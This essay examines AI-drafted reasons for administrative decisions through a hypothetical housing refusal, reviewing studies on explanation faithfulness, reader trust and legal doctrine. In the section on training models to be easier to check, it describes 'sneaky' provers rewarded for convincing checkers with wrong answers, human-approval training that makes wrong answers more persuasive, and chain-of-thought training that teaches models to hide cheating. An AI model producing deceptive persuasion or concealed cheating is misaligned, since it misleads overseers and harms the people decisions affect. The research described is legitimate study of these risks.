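A reader without the time or training to check citations could ask a second AI system to do it. Liu and colleagues tested this with extracts from legal briefs, half of which they had altered to include an error. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84.4% of the faulty citations. It caught 83% of the citations that misrepresented a case but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and that share would be higher in documents with fewer errors.

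Checking also depends on access to the sources. People without lawyers usually can't search commercial legal databases, so neither they nor any free tool they use can confirm some real cases.

Models can misdescribe a source even when they have it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems received research papers and made 38 claims that a paper nearly matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 right ones. A second pass is therefore worth running, but its approval doesn't prove that a claim is right.

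### What explanations and sources do to readers

People have to notice an error before any of this helps them. In 2025, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people AI-generated answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

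However, Li and Aral's 2025 experiment, on a large sample representative of the US population, found that links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when the links and citations were wrong or invented. This finding and Kim and colleagues' can both be true, because Kim and colleagues measured whether people adopted an answer, while Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share it. Links can help people who open them find mistakes, but can also make a page look reliable to people who don't.

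Many people don't open the source. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Some of those users may have found what they needed in the overview, so the drop doesn't directly measure careless reading.

Length and style also affect how much readers trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, doctors judged some AI-generated medical answers inaccurate, but 300 people without medical training rated those answers about as highly as answers written by doctors. In 2025, Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. Participants who didn't know who had written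 the advice were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer.

Explanations alone therefore seem to make readers more trusting in general, while sources help some readers catch errors under some conditions. None of these experiments tested people contesting a decision about themselves. Ms Marsh knows that she enclosed a GP's letter, so she is better placed to notice an error about it than someone answering a stranger's trivia question would be, but this knowledge doesn't help her if the decision misstates the law.

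### Training models to be easier to check

OpenAI tried to train this property directly in 2024 with a "prover-verifier game". A strong model wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much weaker model, the checker, judged whether they were right. The strong model earned a reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. The checker learned from both kinds of solution.

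As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at catching the sneaky ones. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to evaluate, but the more readable model gained only about half as much accuracy. The method also needed problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward, and a judgment such as "reasonable to stay" has no known answer.

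Two months later, Wen and colleagues showed that training a model with human approval as the reward instead made it no better at the tasks. But people with a few minutes per answer approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming.

Training on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its cheating, so OpenAI's researchers have since advised developers not to put strong pressure on it. Training the final answer for readability is safer. A council's refusal letter is part of the final answer, so developers could still train a model to make it readable, but its readers would then be judging text that training had made persuasive as well as clear.

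### Which steps are worth checking?

A reviewer with limited time to check a long chain of reasoning would want to start with the steps that most affected the answer. Du and colleagues tested whether other models could identify those steps from the text alone, by comparing the models' ratings of each step with its measured effect on the answer.

Important steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the smallest model. The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were in fact important, compared with 8% to 16% for reasoning that ended in a right answer.

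The judges were models, so people might do better, but there is no obvious reason to expect it. The reasoning came from small Qwen models working mostly on mathematics.

In another experiment, closer to Ms Marsh's case, Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral disputes, with and without a hint that the person describing the dispute had done nothing wrong. At least one step changed the likely verdict in 58% of the model's responses without the hint, compared with 15% with it. An officer's remark could similarly lead a model to write a page of sensible reasoning in which no step affects the answer, and an adviser who checked every sentence would not be checking what determined that answer.

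### Letting fixed rules decide

A designer can limit what the model does so that readers don't have to judge free text. In one design, the model only extracts facts from the documents, and a program applies the rules. For the £16,000 savings limit, the model extracts "£17,200" from a bank statement, and the program compares the two figures and issues a refusal.

Given that figure, the program's reason is then the real cause of the refusal. The claimant can check the figure and the rule separately. The program can also list every other ground for refusal, which deals with the problem of reasons that are true but don't help the claimant. A reviewer who reruns the program on the same facts will always get the same result.

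Errors can still enter when the model reads the file or when somebody translates the law into code. Suppose a case depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18% of cases (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will contain at least one wrong fact. The form may also have no box for an unusual circumstance, such as savings that belong to the claimant's mother.

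The main drawback is that the program can't apply a word like "reasonable". Somebody would have to enter "reasonable to stay: yes" as if it were a fact, and the program would then produce a faultless derivation from the one judgement that Ms Marsh disputes.

### Arguments that users can correct

Argument graphs leave more room for judgement. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system called ArgEval. A language model first reads the general guidelines and writes arguments for and against each possible decision. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition under which the argument applies. For an individual case, the model only extracts the facts. A fixed calculation then drops the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest.

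An invented graph for Ms Marsh shows how the calculation works. The claim is that she could reasonably have stayed. Two arguments support it: the damp was slight (0.6), and the landlord had offered repairs (0.5). Their combined strength is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The boy's asthma counts against the claim. If the claim starts at 0.5, its final score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (strength for − strength against).

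| Strength of the asthma argument | Calculation | Score for "reasonable to stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because the model missed the GP's letter | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0) | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) | 0.45 |

Her adviser could see at once that the graph had no argument about asthma. If the graph included one at 0.7, he could argue for 0.9, which would bring the score below one half. He would then have a specific number to dispute, which the paragraph in her letter doesn't give him. But the numbers look more precise than they are. A language model assigned them, and the graph doesn't show why the model assigned 0.7.

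Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The best version matched the recommended answer 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than a language model asked directly. The worst version matched it 44.3% of the time, so accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the graph.

One version recommended surgery for a patient whose tumour was in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The graph correctly included the reasons against surgery, but the model had failed to recognise from the patient's description that they applied. The researchers clarified two descriptions of the facts to extract and adjusted some strengths for a different treatment. These corrections, all prompted by one patient, raised the match rate across all patients from 80% to 88%.

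A correction therefore helps later applicants as well as the person who complained. A mistaken correction would likewise harm them, so a council would need to control who could make corrections. Dejl and colleagues made the changes themselves and ran no study with users, so nobody knows whether a doctor or a housing adviser would find the right number to change.

### Evidence that the model must quote

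A simpler design makes the model quote its evidence word for word. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Kong, Youssef and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify messages on industrial networks as normal or critical. The model then had to copy the parts of the message that supported its decision, and a program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the original.

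The researchers then deleted the quoted parts and reran the classification. The decision changed in 73% of cases. When they kept only the quoted parts, in 96% of cases the decision stayed the same with no loss of confidence. So the quotations usually contained information that mattered to the result, and a reviewer with access to the model could repeat the test on any single decision.

Deletion changed 95% of "critical" decisions but only 44% of "normal" ones, probably because a message often counts as normal when it contains no warning signs, and a model can't quote what isn't there. The same would apply if an application were refused because the applicant had supplied no evidence.

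Each message also had only six short fields, so deleting two or three removed much of the input. A housing file has many pages, and several passages may support the same conclusion, so deleting one quotation might change nothing. The test also can't prove that the model's original decision relied on the quotations, because the model selected them afterwards.

Accurate quotations can still mislead by omission. A draft could quote Ms Marsh's statement that she gave up her tenancy, pass the deletion test, and never mention the GP. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a design that points out both omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony, so that a person can check them. A council could do something similar fairly easily by listing under each draft the enclosed documents it doesn't quote. The officer would have seen the GP's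 letter on that list before he signed.

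## Should a generated statement of reasons count as the decision-maker's reasons?

Suppose the council improves its software, and Ms Marsh's new refusal letter deals with every document she sent. It accepts that her son has asthma, notes that the GP didn't blame the flat for it, and concludes that she could reasonably have stayed. The officer signs it without opening the GP's letter. Her original refusal was bad on almost any view, because it ignored her main evidence. The new one gives respectable reasons, but nobody at the council has considered them, and legal scholars disagree about whether that matters.

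### A person must have considered the case

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, gives the strictest answer. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) argues that officials can't delegate the duty to think about a case. He relies on *Tickner*, the Australian case about the sealed envelopes. One judge said that assistants may help a minister find out what the documents contain, but that the minister must judge their worth himself. Another said that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations. She also expected the minister to appreciate who was making the representations. Pasquale thinks a model could only simulate that appreciation, by predicting the words of someone who had it.

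The duty has limits. In another Australian case, the submissions to a minister ran to more than 700 pages. Pasquale doesn't expect a minister to read them all, but says the minister should personally consider the core arguments and any point that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests appointing more ministers or having parliament give the job to more people. Ms Marsh's officer had only one short letter to read, so he would fail even this weaker duty.

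Pasquale argues that judges' practice of signing opinions drafted by their clerks doesn't justify officials signing reasons drafted by a model. First, a clerk has experience of the world in which she applies the law, while a model predicts tokens and has no sense of what a refusal would do to the person receiving it. Second, cases like *Tickner* require the official to engage with the arguments himself, so even an excellent clerk's draft wouldn't be enough.

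His point about experience is weaker than it looks. A model produces text by predicting tokens, but that doesn't by itself show that it can't apply a rule to facts. A clerk fresh from law school may never have lived in a damp flat either. His point about engagement is strong, but it applies equally to drafts by humans. If the officer had read the whole file and agreed with every sentence of the draft, Ms Marsh would have little to complain about.

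There may be a better reason to treat clerks and models differently. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when trying to justify a result reveals that the result is wrong. A clerk who can't make the argument work will usually tell the judge. But a model will often write a fluent defence of a refusal and, on another run, an equally fluent defence of a grant, so the officer never learns that one of them was hard to defend.

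Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that people mostly accept judicial opinions because an opinion represents principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. A model can produce the opinion without that reasoning. They call this "Potemkin interpretation".

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) considers a system that scores disability claims by the words in them, and whose stated reasons would almost certainly not be the causes of its decisions. In the example, a claimant needs 100 points. A medical note that she "ambulates" subtracts 50 points, but only 25 if it adds that she uses a walker and can manage 300 feet. Machine learning could add exceptions to the exceptions until nobody could explain a score. The agency might then ask a chatbot to write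 an opinion justifying the result in the style of past rulings.

Pasquale and Malgieri would exclude chatbot-written opinions from official decisions because these imitate explanations without reliably identifying the grounds. They are right when the chatbot explains a score that another system produced, since it has no access to whatever produced the score. Their argument is weaker when one model both recommends a result and explains it, because the same facts may have shaped the recommendation and the explanation.

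The code of conduct at Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal forbids non-judicial members from using generative AI for guidance on the outcome of a case or to produce any part of their reasons. In her 2025 speech *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia also treats writing reasons as a high-risk use of generative AI.

### Judge the reasons, whoever wrote them

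Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, takes nearly the opposite view in *Vavilov and Generative AI*. He argues that under Canada's leading case on judicial review, courts assess whether the stated reasons are cogent, regardless of how they were generated. Even a decision made by a model could therefore be reasonable if its reasons met the standard that courts apply to officials. He rejects the objection that the true basis of such a decision lies in an opaque technical process.

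Canadian courts already treat human officials much like this. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes *Mehrara* (2024), in which an immigration officer used Chinook when refusing a study permit. Chinook, also at issue in *Haghshenas*, offers officers pre-written reasons for refusal. The applicants asked for the officer's working notes, but the judge denied the request because an official's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the reasons are adequate. He still overturned the refusal because the reasons didn't answer the applicants' detailed evidence. The applicants won without learning anything more about the software, and Ms Marsh could successfully challenge her original letter in the same way.

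Officials also adopt other people's words. In *Cojocaru* (2013), the trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs largely from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a judgment only if it shows that the judge failed to think about the issues. Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?* divides writing into knowing what to say, getting words down and deciding whether they are good enough. A model could get the words down while a person did the rest.

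People are also unreliable about their own motives, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings showed, so a rule that counts reasons only if they caused the decision might invalidate many human decisions too. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, suggested in 2019 that people should evaluate an AI judge by whether its opinions are persuasive. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that justification is as important to a court's legitimacy as the outcome. That doesn't quite answer Volokh, who also cares about justification but thinks readers can find it in the opinion itself.

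Cary Coglianese, who, with David Lehr, has argued that machine learning can fit within existing American administrative law, would look at an AI tool's record as well as the text it generates. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he argues that an agency may rely on an AI tool if tests show that it performs better than people. He thinks that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be unlawful.

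A chatbot's plausible reasons aren't enough on their own. Coglianese reports that ChatGPT will recommend lowering the US limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60, and will give reasons. The Environmental Protection Agency couldn't lawfully rely on that answer alone. It sets a single national limit, so there is no series of similar decisions on which to test the chatbot, and the agency would itself have to study the limit's consequences.

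Councils make enough housing decisions to test their tools. A council could run its tool on 500 closed files and compare the results with an experienced panel's. The panel would have to mark the reasons as well as the results. Without this test, the improved letter might satisfy Diab's standard but not Coglianese's.

### The case for rubber stamps

A defender of the officer could also admit that the officer didn't think, but deny that this is always wrong. The legal scholar Adam Samaha defines rubber-stamping as following another person's view without serious second thought while holding the formal authority to decide. He finds the case against it "surprisingly limited", according to the abstract of his article "Rubber Stamps" in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. Overworked officials can't examine everything, so it may make sense for them to rubber-stamp routine work and save their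 attention for harder cases.

Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2026, says that a rubber stamp separates formal authority from actual power. It is often worse than the alternatives, because it takes more resources than letting the drafter decide openly and adds little to the quality of the decision. For Ms Marsh, it could be worse than open automation. If the council admitted that the model decides, UK data protection law would entitle her to be told and to have a human intervene, whereas a signature makes it look as if a human already has.

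American law requires officials to give their decisions some thought, but courts rarely check that they did. In a 1936 case about stockyard charges, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift the evidence, but the official making the decision had to consider it. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges shouldn't probe how the official had reached his conclusion. Samaha likewise describes the law's demand for thoughtfulness as modest and probably unenforceable.

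He adds that machines that write reasons make rubber-stamping easier to hide. This is a serious problem for Diab. The judge in *Mehrara* accepted that the official had considered the evidence because the reasons analysed it. That inference used to be fairly safe, because someone normally had to read a letter to write about it. Ms Marsh's improved letter discusses the GP's evidence, which the officer never opened. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects something similar in courts, where opinions will become easier to produce and often less deliberative.

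### When the answer depends on the case

Even Pasquale would let a computer make some decisions without a human. If a camera films a driver running a red light, a computer can issue the ticket with a one-line description. It can also process an application for a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal fairly quickly to a person nearby. He thinks cases this simple and low-stakes are relatively rare.

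Pasquale and Malgieri make a different exception for urgent help, where a scoring system could pay the neediest quickly, outside the ordinary procedure and without written reasons. Someone who has just received a benefit seldom needs reasons in order to challenge it. Some claimants die waiting for benefits. Of about 1.04 million American disability claims from one year, 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably had to wait for benefits they were due.

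A council could copy this by accepting every "Grant" from the model and having an officer decide every "Refuse" afresh. That would have protected Ms Marsh. But there are fewer council homes than applicants, so a mistaken grant pushes another family down the list, and they never receive a letter about it.

*Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) treats the lack of reasons as a drawback that benefits can outweigh. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that a prediction nobody can explain or check fails to respect people as agents who can respond to what the state does to them, although the harm is sometimes small. They exempt outputs that people can verify for themselves, such as a match between a face and a photograph. That exemption would cover a savings figure but not the judgment "reasonable to stay".

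Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the combined effect of many such decisions. The sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as part of the "disenchantment" of the world, in which people came to expect explanations instead of mysteries. Inscrutable predictions could reverse this. Fluent generated reasons would not solve the problem if they are unfaithful, because citizens would understand less about how the state treats them even as they received more explanations.

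Some questions may call for human judgement however well a model writes. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, who include among these questions cases where a standard is too imprecise for settled facts to determine whether it is met. "Reasonable to stay" fits this description well. Under their argument, the officer would make that judgement, but a model could still check dates and savings.

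The design of the system matters as well as the subject of the decision. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that authorities can sometimes meet their duty with generated reasons, if the system lets officials oversee it effectively. But councils would design these systems under pressure. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. An organisation with a growing backlog has a motive to classify its decisions as low-stakes and its oversight as effective, so somebody else should make those judgements.

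### Do the reasons have to be the causes?

Pasquale's argument requires that the official's own thinking produce the decision. It doesn't require the model's draft to be faithful, because an official who considered the file properly could adopt a paragraph that bad reasons had caused the model to produce. Diab would allow reasons that neither moved the official nor caused the model's output, as long as they justify the result.

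The difference matters most after a successful challenge. If the officer's remark actually produced "Refuse", Ms Marsh could prove that the damp was severe and still be refused again on new grounds, because the reason she disproved had little effect on the decision. Courts that judge only the text would have to reject such reasons one at a time.

An auditor could check whether this happens by counting how often the council refused the same person again on new grounds after reviewers overturned the first refusal. If this were much more common after generated reasons than after reasons officers wrote themselves, it would suggest the generated reasons were less connected to the real causes of the refusals. The auditor would need to compare similar cases, because officers may give the difficult files to the model. If the rates were equal, Diab's position would seem much easier to defend.

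### What does a signature prove?

*You Couldn't Make it Up* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026), by the Canadian lawyer Paul Daly, describes a Quebec case about whether an arbitrator had really made the decision he signed. All the articles and rulings he relied on in a dispute over health services in Montreal turned out not to exist, and they were central to his legal analysis. The Superior Court set the award aside because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. It accepted that clerks and colleagues may help with drafting, and that a decision might survive if AI had caused only minor errors.

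Daly is optimistic that generated reasons could be clearer than those an official would write alone. He also concludes from the ruling that, although judges normally keep their deliberations secret, invented sources could justify making a decision-maker explain how he used the model and hand over his prompts. This works only while the mistakes are obvious, because a lazy arbitrator with a better model, whose citations were all real, might never be asked to explain.

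Institutions can also fail to notice invented sources. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* (2026) reports that Tasmania's parole board used a document containing invented case law when it banned a woman convicted of murder from speaking to the media. Discovery of the invented cases helped to overturn the ban. If the board reviewed the document, it missed the kind of error that is easiest to check.

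Little direct evidence shows how often officials change generated drafts. *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026) describes a 2024 Harvard Business School experiment with 228 evaluators screening early-stage innovations. Those who received AI recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely than the control group to agree with them, and written rationales added another 5 points. Explanations had a similar effect on ordinary readers. However, deferring to good advice isn't a mistake, and the experiment didn't involve decisions like whether a family should have a home.

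Older systems that sort people into categories give a rough idea of how often officials intervene. Polish job centres once used software to assign unemployed people to one of three categories of support. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They may have agreed with the software or lacked the time to question it.

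A low rate of changes is informative when the error rate of the drafts is also known. If 9% of a council's drafts contain a serious fault and officers change only 1% of all drafts, at least 8% go out with a serious fault uncorrected. A high rate is less informative because the changes may be minor, such as edits to the greeting. The council would need to record which changes affected the result, the findings of fact or the reasons.

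The workflow can also discourage referees from making changes. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, as Pasquale quotes it, a referee who agrees with the model signs the decision, while one who disagrees revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The investigations should produce useful data about disagreements, but referees can avoid extra work and possible questions from management by agreeing with the model.

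An experiment could test more directly whether officers consider a case before signing. The council would take closed files on which the model had produced both "Refuse" and "Grant", and randomly give each officer one of the two drafts. Suppose 95% of officers sign the refusals and 90% sign the grants. At least 85% (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) would sign whichever draft they received. This might be defensible in borderline cases, where either decision could be reasonable. If it also happened in clear cases, a signature would be almost no evidence that the officer had considered the case.

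The council could also plant a known error, such as an omitted GP's letter, in some practice drafts and count how many officers notice. This would be a form of what Samaha calls a thoughtfulness audit. He expects such audits and live explanations to work better than measures like personal sign-offs and waiting periods, but to cost more. A live explanation might take five minutes. A manager would ask the officer to explain, without looking at the draft, why the boy's asthma didn't change the result.

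### One official's mistake and a model's

Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, it may repeat the same mistake across more cases. Suppose 500 applicants a year enclose medical letters, and 25 officials share the cases equally. One official who ignores such letters affects 20 applicants, whereas a model that ignores them could affect all 500 if the officials sign whatever it drafts.

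Ms Marsh's right to a review would also protect her much less if the reviewing officer relied on the same generated summary as the first officer. If each officer independently misses a letter 10% of the time, both miss it in 1% of cases, or five of the 500. If both rely on a summary that leaves the letter out 10% of the time, both miss it in 50 cases. A council could avoid this by requiring reviewers to start from the original documents.

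On the other hand, a consistent fault is easier to find and repair. An auditor who discovers that the model ignores medical letters can have the instructions changed and every affected file rerun, whereas 25 officers may each overlook different things and keep no record of it. Whether centralised mistakes are worse therefore depends partly on whether anyone looks for them and whether the council reopens old cases, since a successful challenge by Ms Marsh alone would leave the other 499 decisions in place.

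To compare the risks, a council could give the same closed files to several officers and to the model, then record which mistakes each makes. If the model's errors fell repeatedly on parents of sick children while the officers' errors were scattered, a lower overall error rate wouldn't be enough to show that the model was less risky.
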